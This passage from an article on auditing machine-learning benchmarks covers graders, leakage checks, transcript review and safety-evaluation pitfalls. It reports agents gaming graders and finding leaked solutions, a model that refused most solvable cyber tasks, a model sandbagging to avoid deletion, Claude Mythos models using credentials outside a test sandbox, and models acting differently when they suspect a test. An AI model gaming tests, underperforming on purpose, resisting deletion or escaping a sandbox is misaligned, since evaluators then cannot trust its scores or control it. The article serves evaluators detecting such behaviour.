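A correct solution must pass the grader. If it fails, the task may be impossible or the grader too strict, either of which can understate the baseline. Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark include a program that solves its tasks automatically. But one passing solution is weak evidence that the grader accepts correct work, because other correct solutions may take a different route. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found eight valid solutions that the automatic checks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, had rejected.

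An evaluation must fail a solution that is known to be broken. For a numerical metric, the equivalent check is to score a set of forecasts with a known error. If every forecast misses by 10 kWh, the mean squared error must be 100 kWh². A script that reports 0.0625 is using the normalized scale. The test inputs must also distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

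In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) describes a September 2026 check of a test suite for four small programming tasks, using reference solutions and 16 deliberately broken programs. The reference solutions passed, and the suite caught 15 of the broken programs. The remaining one sorted the caller's own list instead of a copy. The test meant to catch this used a list that was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing.

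Even if the 16 programs were a random sample of possible mistakes, the suite's true catch rate could be as low as 70%. Gozel also checked each test against the sentences in the task description and found that two tests, including the one with the sorted list, required something that wasn't in the description.

A harness can pass all its own checks and still contain serious faults. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, November 2026) describes a harness for AI agents that help banks check their credit models. Successive versions passed 15 of 15, 41 of 41 and 62 of 62 checks, but later reviews found nine defects in them. In one version, the comparison code never ran the program it was meant to compare, so every comparison passed. In another, the miss rate left out missing answers.

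Ahmadi Achachlouei then recreated these defects in 16 faulty copies of the harness. Three passed the checks until new ones were added to catch them. The current suite rejects all 16, but because it includes those added checks, this is little evidence of how well it would find an unfamiliar fault. One of the original defects was wording that hinted at the right answer, and three reworded hints still pass all 64 current checks.

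### A known model with a known score

Rerunning a model with a well-established score tests the whole pipeline at once. A difference of a point or two may be due to chance, but a gap as wide as the one between Llama-2-7B's two TriviaQA scores points to a fault. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) bases each research task on a published baseline that people have first reproduced.

A simple old model with an established score can also serve as a control. If logistic regression also jumps by 20 points in the new pipeline, the gain probably comes from the data or the scoring. This control fails if the same fault affected the established score, for example because everyone uses the same public dataset with the same duplicates.

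When no model has an established score, a team can write agents of known quality. Ahmadi Achachlouei scripted four flawed agents, including one that only repeated problems automatic tests had already reported and another that reported harmless changes as defects. All four scored 4 of 6 cases on ordinary accuracy, which showed that it was the wrong metric for judging what an agent adds.

### Which control exposes which error

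The table assumes that each control runs through the whole pipeline. "Partly" means that the control exposes the error only under some conditions.

| Error | Shuffled labels | Constant answer or idle agent | Question removed | Reference solution | Broken solutions | Known model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on different scales | partly | partly | partly | missed | caught | caught |
| Input that encodes the answer | missed | missed | partly | missed | missed | partly |
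| Copies of test cases in the training set | partly | missed | partly | missed | missed | partly |
| Columns chosen or encoded with all the labels | caught | missed | missed | missed | missed | partly |
| Oversampling before the split | caught | partly | missed | missed | missed | partly |
| Test-set tuning | partly | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Baseline scored too low | missed | partly | missed | partly | missed | caught |
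| Scoring code that accepts wrong answers | partly | partly | partly | missed | partly | partly |
| Scoring code that skips failed cases | missed | caught | missed | missed | partly | partly |

Shuffling exposes copied cases only if all copies of a case receive the same new label. If each row gets its own label, the copies' labels conflict and memorizing them no longer helps. The first three controls reveal mixed scales only when someone compares the control's score with the baseline's. Broken solutions catch the kinds of mistake their builder thought of, and they expose skipped cases only if some of the solutions crash.

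Removing the question can expose another input that encodes the answer, as long as that input is kept. Gihawi and colleagues did something similar when they kept only microbes with raw counts of zero and still identified cancers from the normalized values. Shuffling the cancer types would probably have missed that fault, because the normalization software had never received the cancer types. Its output would have stayed the same and would no longer have matched the shuffled labels.

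### Limits set by hardware and arithmetic

Some results are impossible whatever the pipeline does. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark of GPU programs, works out the shortest possible time for multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 SXM5. The standard method takes 2*n*³ operations, or about 137 billion. The chip's peak rate is about 990 trillion operations per second for BF16, a 16-bit number format:

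$$\frac{137 \times 10^{9}}{990 \times 10^{12}\ \text{per second}} \approx 0.138\ \text{ms}$$

The chip must also read both matrices from memory and write the result. Moving these 96 megabytes takes at least 0.029 ms at 3.35 terabytes per second. Computing and moving data can overlap, so the minimum runtime is the longer of the two times. A program that reports a BF16 result from the standard method in less than 0.138 ms is not doing the full calculation. Even a time very close to this minimum is suspicious, because the minimum assumes that the chip is never idle and that starting the program takes no time.

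The limit depends on the precision. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same chip peaks at about 67 trillion operations per second, so the limit is about 2 ms. For 8-bit numbers, the peak is twice the BF16 rate, so the limit is 0.07 ms. A program that switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore finish faster than the BF16 limit of 0.138 ms, but its answers will be less precise than the task requires.

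An algorithm that uses fewer operations also lowers the limit. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies matrices in blocks and needs seven block multiplications where the standard method needs eight. Applying it once lowers the limit to about 0.121 ms, ignoring some extra additions. The memory limit of 0.029 ms still applies because any algorithm has to read the matrices and write the result.

This check catches only impossible results. If a program really takes 0.6 ms and a faulty timer records 0.2 ms, the false threefold speedup passes. The lab has seen such timing faults, in which a program does its work in one GPU queue while the harness times another.

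Errors in the answer key can also limit the score a correct system can get. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A score of 99% would suggest that the system has learned the answer key, including its errors.

### How much a passed check is worth

In the opening example, 100,000 experiments produced 1,000 large gains from faults (1%) and 95 real ones (0.095%). If a check catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound results, a fault passes with probability 0.20 and a sound result with probability 0.95. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

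| Checks passed | Faults remaining | Real gains remaining | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 95 | 91% |
| 1 | 200 | 90 | 69% |
| 2 | 40 | 86 | 32% |
| 3 | 8 | 81 | 9% |

A result that passes one check is still more likely than not to have a fault. If it passes three, the chance of a fault falls to 9%, but running three checks also wrongly flags 14 of the 95 real gains at least once.

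These figures assume that each check catches faults that earlier checks missed as often as it catches any others. If all three checks miss the same 200 faults, the second and third remove no further faults. A result that passes all three then has a 71% chance of being faulty, slightly higher than after one check, because the extra checks have only discarded real gains. Even if only 100 of the 1,000 faults are undetectable by every check, and each check still catches 80% overall, the chance after three passes is about 55%.

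The coverage table shows where this can happen. A model that predicts house prices from the purchase tax will pass the shuffled-label, constant-answer, reference-solution and broken-solution controls, because none of them tests for this leak.

One task in Gozel's experiments was to merge time intervals that overlap or touch. Many candidate programs also merged intervals with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and the tests that the search could see did not cover this case. The second check was an AI judge, which quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of 96 programs scored high on the two checks combined but failed the hidden tests. When asked to solve the task itself, the judge model succeeded in only one of three attempts.

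Too much agreement can be a warning sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculate the probability that a suspect is guilty when every witness picks that suspect from a police line-up. Their model assumes even odds of guilt at the start. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of line-ups, a bias makes each witness pick the suspect 90% of the time, regardless of guilt. The probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and then falls as more witnesses agree, because a long unanimous run is more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one.

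The same reasoning applies to a check that never fails. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound results, the chance that it flags none of 100 is 0.6%, so a perfect record suggests that it has stopped working. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe such failures on a healthcare platform that its operator built with coding agents. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. The agents that reviewed the code also came from the same family of models as the one that wrote it, and may have shared its blind spots. The operator came to trust a test only after recreating the problem it was meant to detect and seeing the test fail.

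## Re-scoring, reading transcripts and checking reported numbers

Outsiders often lack the working pipeline that control runs need, but they can still examine the original run's code, published scores, raw model outputs and, for an agent, the transcript of everything it saw and did.

An auditor can find more flaws with the logs and code than with the paper alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured the difference on research that AI systems had carried out and written up on their own. They had a language model judge whether the research contained flaws such as leakage or selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Some flaws can't be detected from the paper alone. For example, both of the systems they tested used test scores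 to decide which experiments to write up, and a reader who sees only the chosen experiments can't tell.

### Scores that cannot all be true

With only the paper, an auditor can check whether the reported scores are arithmetically possible. On a test of 30 questions, a single run can get 21 right (70.0%) or 22 right (73.3%), but it cannot score 71.5%. An average over several runs could round to 71.5%, but only with at least nine runs, so a paper that reports this score from three runs contains a mistake. This check stops working on large tests, because with 1,000 questions a single run can produce every percentage with one decimal place.

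On larger tests, an auditor can use the fact that different scores constrain each other. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a classifier identifies correctly, and specificity is the same for negative cases. With *p* positive and *n* negative cases,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity} + n \times \text{specificity}}{p + n}$$

If a test set has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, accuracy must be the mean of sensitivity and specificity. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity then has 85% accuracy, so a paper that reports 88% is wrong about either one of the scores or the class balance of the test set. Whatever the class sizes, accuracy cannot exceed the higher of sensitivity and specificity.

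*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turns this idea into a general test covering 20 common scores. The test searches for whole numbers of correctly classified positive and negative cases that would reproduce all the reported scores after rounding. If there are none, the described experiment cannot have produced those scores. The test involves no statistics and so raises no false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the scores or the description is wrong. It is available in a free Python package, described in *mlscorecheck* (2023).

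They tried it on one of the premature-birth papers whose near-perfect results came from oversampling before the split. The paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733. Solving the formula above for the share of positive cases gives

$$\frac{0.9733 - 0.9447}{0.9733 - 0.9139} \approx 48\%$$

But only 38 of the 300 recordings in the dataset, or 13%, were of premature births. The paper mentioned raising the number of premature cases to 244 by oversampling, without making clear whether the test set included the synthetic ones. With 244 premature and 262 full-term cases, the premature share is 48.2%, so the test set almost certainly included them.

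This shortcut is exact only if every group in the cross-validation has the same mix of classes. Fazekas and Kovács therefore tested all 918 ways to divide the original classes among five groups, and none could have produced the three scores. An earlier team had to rebuild the methods of 11 papers to reach the same diagnosis.

The test also showed that papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina had measured accuracy over different areas of the image. The photographs show a disc on a dark rectangle, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside the disc. A program can easily label those pixels correctly, so counting them raises accuracy. A program that gets 94% of the pixels inside the disc right can reach 95.8% over the whole rectangle. Papers usually didn't specify which area they had used. In an earlier audit of 100 papers, the same research group checked the scores against both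 possibilities. About 30% of the scores fitted neither, and each of the others fitted only one. Many published rankings had therefore compared scores from different areas.

*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, January 2026) cites that 30% as a share of papers, but it is a share of scores. Its own audit covers a random sample of 101 papers, published from 2019 to 2023, on models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. The audit found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. Nearly half the issues were reporting problems, such as a missing link or a paywall, which make errors harder to find but don't inflate a score. The more serious issues included 31 papers in which the researchers either had not tested on held-out data or had not made clear whether they had. The audit did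 not check the scores for consistency, but an earlier audit of 49 papers in the same field did and found demonstrable errors in 22.

An inconsistency can have an innocent cause. One much-cited paper on skin lesions failed the test because its researchers had averaged over the two classes in an unusual way that made sensitivity equal to accuracy. Consistent scores are only weak evidence that an experiment is sound, because a classifier that reads the answer from a leaked column will also have consistent scores. The test detected the premature-birth leak only because oversampling had changed the make-up of the test set.

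### What the code reveals

Research on civil-war prediction shows how much access to code helps an auditor. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an early draft, Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) found 15 recent papers that predicted civil war and tested their models on held-out data. Twelve came with complete code and data. They read the text and code of all twelve and found errors in four that were visible only in the code. These were the only four of the twelve that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

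The four errors were not independent, so the 1 in 495 chance of random errors falling on exactly those four of the twelve papers does not apply. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and more than 95% of the values in its test set were missing. Two other teams then reused a dataset that the first had filled in. One of them tried to correct mistakes in the first team's published materials but missed this one. Without the leak, the lead of that team's complex models over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.015 in AUC. The four errors therefore came from two separate mistakes, one of which spread and made a false result look independently confirmed.

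Someone had to read the code to find the leaks, because rerunning it would not have exposed them. In three of the four cases, a rerun reproduced the published scores almost exactly because it repeated the same mistake. Few papers allow readers to check the code. Only 19 of the 101 in the audit by Destefanis and colleagues linked to it.

Software can do part of the reading. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built a detector that traces data through a program without running it. It marks steps that combine information from several rows, such as computing a mean, and steps that copy rows. It warns if information from test rows reaches the training step, or if the program scores models repeatedly on the same test rows and has no fresh ones for a final test.

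Researchers compared a leak detector's warnings with their own labels for 100 public notebooks, which combine code with its results. The detector worked on 94 of them and reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real (97.6% precision). It missed another 19, so it found 67.8% of the leaks. A notebook had a 21% chance of containing a given kind of leak before the check, and still had an 8% chance when the detector found none of that kind.

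The detector also misses some of the worst leaks, such as an input recorded after the outcome or two records of the same patient, because recognizing them requires knowing what the data mean. Many leaks that it does catch hardly matter. When Yang and colleagues experimented with notebooks from their collection, accuracy often changed little or not at all. Their detector flagged nearly 30% of more than 100,000 notebooks, but far fewer may have seriously inflated scores.

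### The MassSpecGym audit

MassSpecGym is a benchmark for identifying molecules from their mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, June 2026) audited 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year. The audit combined reading papers and code with new experiments, and found evaluation issues in at least 18 of the 26 papers.

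In one of the benchmark's tasks, a model must pick the right molecule from a list of candidates. Random guessing succeeds 0.43% of the time. The harder version of the task withholds the molecule's chemical formula, but some methods used it anyway. Random guessing among only the candidates with the right formula succeeds 12.98% of the time, a 30-fold improvement without using the spectrum.

Another leak came from simulated training data. Some teams train their models on spectra from a simulator, which may itself have learned from the test molecules. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of model with and without this leak:

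| Training data | First choice correct |
|---|---|
| Real spectra only | 9.6% |
| Real spectra, plus simulated ones without a leak | 40.3% |
| Real spectra, plus simulated ones from a simulator trained on the test data, including spectra of the test molecules | 47.0% |

The leak added almost 7 points, but the other 31 points of the gain were real, so an auditor who rejected the whole result because of the leak would have been mostly wrong. A leak may have mattered much more for a system called FRIGID. Its reported accuracy at generating the right molecule was 18.3%, after training partly on molecules chosen for their resemblance to the test molecules. A revised evaluation with different training data gave 9.05%.

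Liu and colleagues also found that projects computed the benchmark's metrics in different ways and copied each other's code without checking it.

### Scoring saved outputs again

If teams have saved their models' raw outputs, an auditor can score them all with the same program, which removes differences in scoring code without rerunning the models. To check the scoring code itself, someone should write a second grader from the benchmark's written rules, without looking at the first, and compare the two graders' scores on each question, because errors can cancel out in the averages. A person then reads each answer that the graders score differently.

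Re-scoring catches parse failures, wrong formulas and skipped cases, but it can't restore an answer that a token limit cut off or show that the model had already seen the question. If the original grader and the re-scoring one use the same library to extract answers, they may share its faults.

When one model beats another by a surprising margin, the quickest check is to read their answers to the questions on which their grades differ. In an invented example, an old model is graded correct on 300 of 500 questions and a new one on 340, a gain of 8 percentage points. Only the new model is graded correct on 60 questions, and only the old model on 20, so there are just 80 pairs of answers to read. If the old model also answered 35 of those 60 questions correctly but the grader could not parse its answers, and all the other grades are right, its true score is 335 and the gain shrinks to 1 percentage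 point.

Someone who reads only these pairs will miss faults that affect both models equally, such as a grader that accepts the same wrong answer from each. It is best to hide which model wrote each answer, because readers who hope for a gain may judge the new model more generously.

Saved outputs also let outsiders revisit old results. SWE-bench, a benchmark on which agents fix real bugs in open-source software, publishes logs of its leaderboard runs. Users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's version history, and they used the logs to check how much this had affected the leaderboard. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cites this case as a reason to publish logs.

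### Reading what agents did

An agent can give a correct final answer without doing the task. To find such cases, CAISI built a tool that uses language models to search the transcripts of its past evaluations. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) reports the results. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that invalidates the score.

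They distinguish solution contamination from grader gaming. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives the solution away, for example in a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task, for example by switching off the check that a program fails.

| Benchmark | Category | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
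| SWE-bench Verified (a checked subset of SWE-bench) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (exploiting known software flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

People checked every success in the table, but the tool may have missed others, so CAISI treats these rates as minimums. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded.

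Averages across models can hide a larger effect on one of them. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified comes from five tasks out of 498, all solved by the same model, while the other four models had no such cases. Cheating raised that model's score by one percentage point, but cheating at this rate could not explain a gain of 10 points. The transcripts come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be very different for more capable agents.

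Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. One model's transcripts stood out because about 30% of them were around 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, most of them entered in the tool for submitting answers. The institute could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

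A model that refuses tasks it could solve makes a misleading baseline. If it could solve 40% of the tasks but refuses a random 30% of them, it scores 28%. A new version that stops refusing scores 40%, a gain of 12 percentage points without any new skill.

### How well automated transcript review works

A single agent run can be too long for anyone to read in full, so evaluators increasingly use language models as reviewers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) measured how reliable these reviewers are. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for four kinds of flaw, and the study compared their verdicts with human grades on 742 reviews of transcripts. The table counts a transcript as flagged if either model flagged it.

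| Flaw | Flawed transcripts flagged | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can find the answer | 75% | 37% |
| The agent can succeed by guessing | 93% | 58% |
| The required answer format is unclear | 61% | 30% |
| The agent's tools don't work | 78% | 15% |

Except for guessing, most flags were false alarms, so people have to check them. Some arose because the reviewer did not understand the task. For example, both models flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, where looking for hidden information is part of the task. CAISI found that its reviewers became more reliable when it told them the intended solution and whether the agent had succeeded.

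The shares in the left-hand number column are also uncertain, because the researchers confirmed few flawed transcripts of some kinds. They confirmed only ten with broken tools, so the true share for that kind could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. The human graders could see the models' verdicts, which may have made them agree with the models more often.

Even so, the method found real problems. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to rerun published research, some answers were in the code for drawing the graphs, so agents could read them without running the experiment.

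Finding nothing in a few transcripts proves little about rare flaws. If a share *r* of transcripts contain a flaw and a reviewer notices a share *s* of those, the chance of finding none in *m* transcripts is

$$(1 - rs)^m$$

If a flaw affects 5% of transcripts, a person who notices 80% of cases has to read about 75 transcripts to bring the chance of missing every case below 5%. An automated reviewer that detects half of cases needs about 120. Mohl and colleagues recommend these sample sizes for ruling out a violation rate above 5%. At the 0.3% rate of cheating found on Cybench, the same person would have to read about 1,250 transcripts.

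Mohl and colleagues point out that reviewers cannot detect faults in the scoring code or the test environment from a transcript unless those faults affect what the agent sees. A transcript of Sakana's program search would probably have shown a program and an impressive speedup, but not the leftover memory that made the program look correct. Transcripts also don't show what an agent could have done under other conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's data showed that some models gave up, but not which of them would have continued with a different prompt.

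### Reporting checklists

Checklists are meant to expose faults before publication. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposed model info sheets contain 21 questions based on their eight types of leakage. Researchers have to explain, for instance, why each input would be available when the model makes its prediction. REFORMS, a broader checklist by 19 researchers from several fields, has 32 items and covers leakage as well as how a paper reports and interprets its results.

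There is little evidence that info sheets and checklists prevent errors. In a 2022 preprint from Princeton University, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that info sheets would have made the leakage detectable in all four civil-war papers. But they designed the sheets and already knew where the errors were. A team unaware of a leak may sincerely write that there is none. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions research from other fields in which reporting standards improved quality, but gives no such measurement for machine learning. It also says that a checklist is far from enough. A convincing test would randomly assign checklists to some research teams, then have auditors count the errors in every team's code.

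Leakage can also be deliberate. Yang and colleagues found tutorials whose writers knowingly tested on part of the training data to keep things simple. A checklist may therefore be more useful to auditors than to the people who fill it in. If a team states that it removed duplicates before splitting the data, an auditor with access to the code can check whether it did.

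## False improvements in safety evaluations

Auditors usually look for a fault when a score seems too high. In a safety evaluation, however, a good result is often a low number, because the test measures how often a model produces something it shouldn't, such as harmful or biased replies. A model that produces nothing will pass many such tests, so a team may mistake a crash for progress if it lowers the rate of harmful replies.

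### Missing outputs counted as safe

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 200 of 1,000 prompts, a rate of 20%. Its developers change the training and run the test again. This time 600 calls time out, and 80 of the 400 replies are harmful. The rate among replies is still 20%, but the scoring script divides 80 by all 1,000 prompts and reports 8%, a 60% reduction.

If *v* is the share of prompts that get a real reply and *h* is the harmful share of those replies, the script reports

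$$\text{reported rate} = v \times h$$

Here *v* fell from 1 to 0.4 while *h* stayed at 0.2. If every call had failed, the script would have reported a perfect 0%.

Dividing by the number of real replies corrects the rate in this example only because the calls failed at random. But if long replies time out more often and harmful replies tend to be long, the rate can still be wrong. If 170 of the original 200 harmful replies are among the 600 that time out, only 30 harmful replies remain among 400, and the rate drops to 7.5% although the model is the same. The safest remedy is to rerun the failed calls. If that is impossible, the team can compare the old and new versions on the 400 prompts that both answered. Each version would give 30 harmful replies on those prompts.

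Some blank replies do make a system safer. If a company's filter deletes harmful replies before the user sees them, a blank may mean the product is working as intended. The harness therefore has to record why each reply is missing, so that it counts blocked replies separately from server errors.

### Dangerous-capability tests with broken tools

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by finding security flaws in software. Developers cite low scores as a reason to consider a model safe to release. The model usually works through tools, such as a command line, and if those tools are broken, a capable model looks harmless. For example, if a model can solve 20 of 50 tasks but the command line doesn't respond in 12 of those 20, it solves only 8, and its score falls from 40% to 16%.

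The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a cyber-capability test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert. A model that gave up quietly would have scored zero, and nobody could have distinguished that score from one caused by a real lack of skill.

Evaluators can catch broken tools by including tasks known to be solvable and discarding the run if the model fails them. Running a reference solution outside the harness shows that a task is solvable but doesn't reveal whether the model's tools work, so the solution has to run through the same tools, with the same permissions and time limits. A few easy tasks that older models solve reliably then test the connection between the harness and the new model.

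One control task is enough to expose a total failure of the tools, but detecting a partial failure takes more. If the tools break in 30% of runs, ten control tasks will all succeed only about 3% of the time, but if the tools break in 5% of runs, all ten will succeed about 60% of the time.

Even when its tools work, a model may not be trying. As in UK AISI's transcripts, it may refuse tasks it could perhaps solve. It may also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Such a model could pass the easy control tasks and still hide what it can do on the dangerous ones.

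### How the test setup changes a safety score

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much a safety score depends on the conditions of the test. The study covers six models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, in the versions available in February 2026. It uses four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias.
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
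- A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe.
- A set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

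Gringras preregistered the study by publishing the hypotheses, scoring rules and plan for the main analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder to choose an analysis for its result and lets readers see what later changed. Gringras switched to a different statistical model, added the sixth AI model, and added new sycophancy questions after realizing that the original ones tested factual knowledge.

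Gringras kept 60,112 of 62,808 records. The largest excluded group was 2,000 records from a provider that ran Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model the study was meant to test. Gringras also excluded 625 empty replies instead of counting them as safe.

On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. At least part of the map-reduce drop came from questions losing their multiple-choice options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of which began with options, but only 8 of the 423 calls that answered the separate parts contained any. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss on those questions, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

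The map-reduce scaffold could also produce an apparent improvement. It raised the share of Llama 4's answers that resisted sycophancy from 11.0% to 29.8%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 49.0% to 32.2%. The change averaged 0.4 percentage points across five models. A developer who tested only Llama 4 could have reported that map-reduce nearly tripled resistance to sycophancy.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same 220 questions on five models. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

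| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

On the safety benchmarks, the format alone shifted the score by about 5 to 20 points. Safety results are often reported as failure rates, and when failures are rare, a shift of five points can look like a large improvement. A team that tested its old model on BBQ with answer options and its new one without them could report that failures had fallen from 5.7% to 0.8%, a cut of 86%, even if the model had not changed. The format also affects which model scores best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often in multiple choice, while Opus 4.6 did in open-ended answers.

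These differences include the effect of using different graders, because software read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Some differences are also based on very few questions. Only ten were about AI, so the true difference there could be anything from −16 to +15 points.

### Faults and choices in the scoring

Gringras also found a parsing bug in a side comparison of ready-made software packages for building agents. One package appeared to score 48 points higher than another on multiple-choice factual questions. The scorer's fallback rule accepted any standalone capital letter, so it read a reply that began "I can determine that..." as the answer "I" and marked it wrong. The bug affected almost only the lower-scoring package, whose replies averaged 765 characters, because the other tended to return a single letter. When Gringras restricted the rule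 to valid answer letters, the gap shrank to 15 points, and the formatting of the replies explained the rest.

Gringras found the bug by reading raw replies next to their scores. The study's many alternative statistical analyses had not revealed it. Reading the replies also showed that the code had left the answer options out of the prompts for the bias questions. As a result, none of the packages ever chose "unknown" on those questions, which looked like strong evidence that agents amplify bias. The 60,112 main runs used a different scorer, which accepted only valid letters.

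An early version of the paper classified refusals by keywords, although the registered plan called for a language-model judge. Gringras later switched to the judge and compared the two methods on 11,622 replies. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, they flagged information leaks in 39.3% of a scaffold's intermediate steps, while the judge flagged 4.4%. A team that switched from keywords to the judge between two versions of a scaffold could have mistaken the difference for an 89% improvement.

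How parse failures are counted also affects the results. The main analysis counts them as unsafe, and a second analysis excludes them. The last column below, derived from the study's figures, shows the change if a harness counted them as safe.

| Model and scaffold | Parse failures, direct and with scaffold | Change if unsafe | Change if left out | Change if safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0%, 3.4% | −1.6 points | +0.6 | +0.7 |
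| Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3%, 5.7% | −14.7 | −10.7 | −9.3 |

For Gemini, whether the scaffold seems to help or harm depends on which rule is used. Opus gets worse under every rule, so that result is more robust. Even in this study, a few failures were scored as safe. In the format experiment, the software could not extract an answer from ten multiple-choice replies and scored five of them as resisting sycophancy.

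Gringras then asked whether one overall safety score could rank the models, using a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. It would be close to 1 if the models kept their relative positions on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same sort. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the overall score could be nearly worthless or very good. Five models are too few to narrow the estimate. Gringras concludes that nobody should use such a score to decide whether to release a model.

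Gringras built the pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, so the prompts and parsing rules may suit that model best. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. The main result therefore holds without Opus, but detecting a subtler advantage for Opus would require another team to rebuild the pipeline with a different model. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. The study did not test dangerous capabilities or deception, so we can't assume the range of 5 to 20 points applies to those evaluations.

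### When the model suspects a test

A large fall in bad behaviour can pass all these checks and still be misleading because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a low rate of bad behaviour may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, raise the question of whether a large safety improvement is real. The company tested the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent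 Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Better training might explain the fall, and so might greater awareness. They predict different results in further tests:

| Test | If training changed the behaviour | If awareness holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress awareness inside Mythos 5.2 | The rate stays near 3% | The rate rises towards 39% |
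| Make the scenarios harder to tell from real work | The rate stays about the same | The rate rises as the scenarios become more realistic |
| Strengthen awareness inside Mythos 5 | The rate stays near 39% | The rate falls towards 3% |
| Examine records of real use | Bad behaviour is as rare as in tests | Bad behaviour is more common than in tests |

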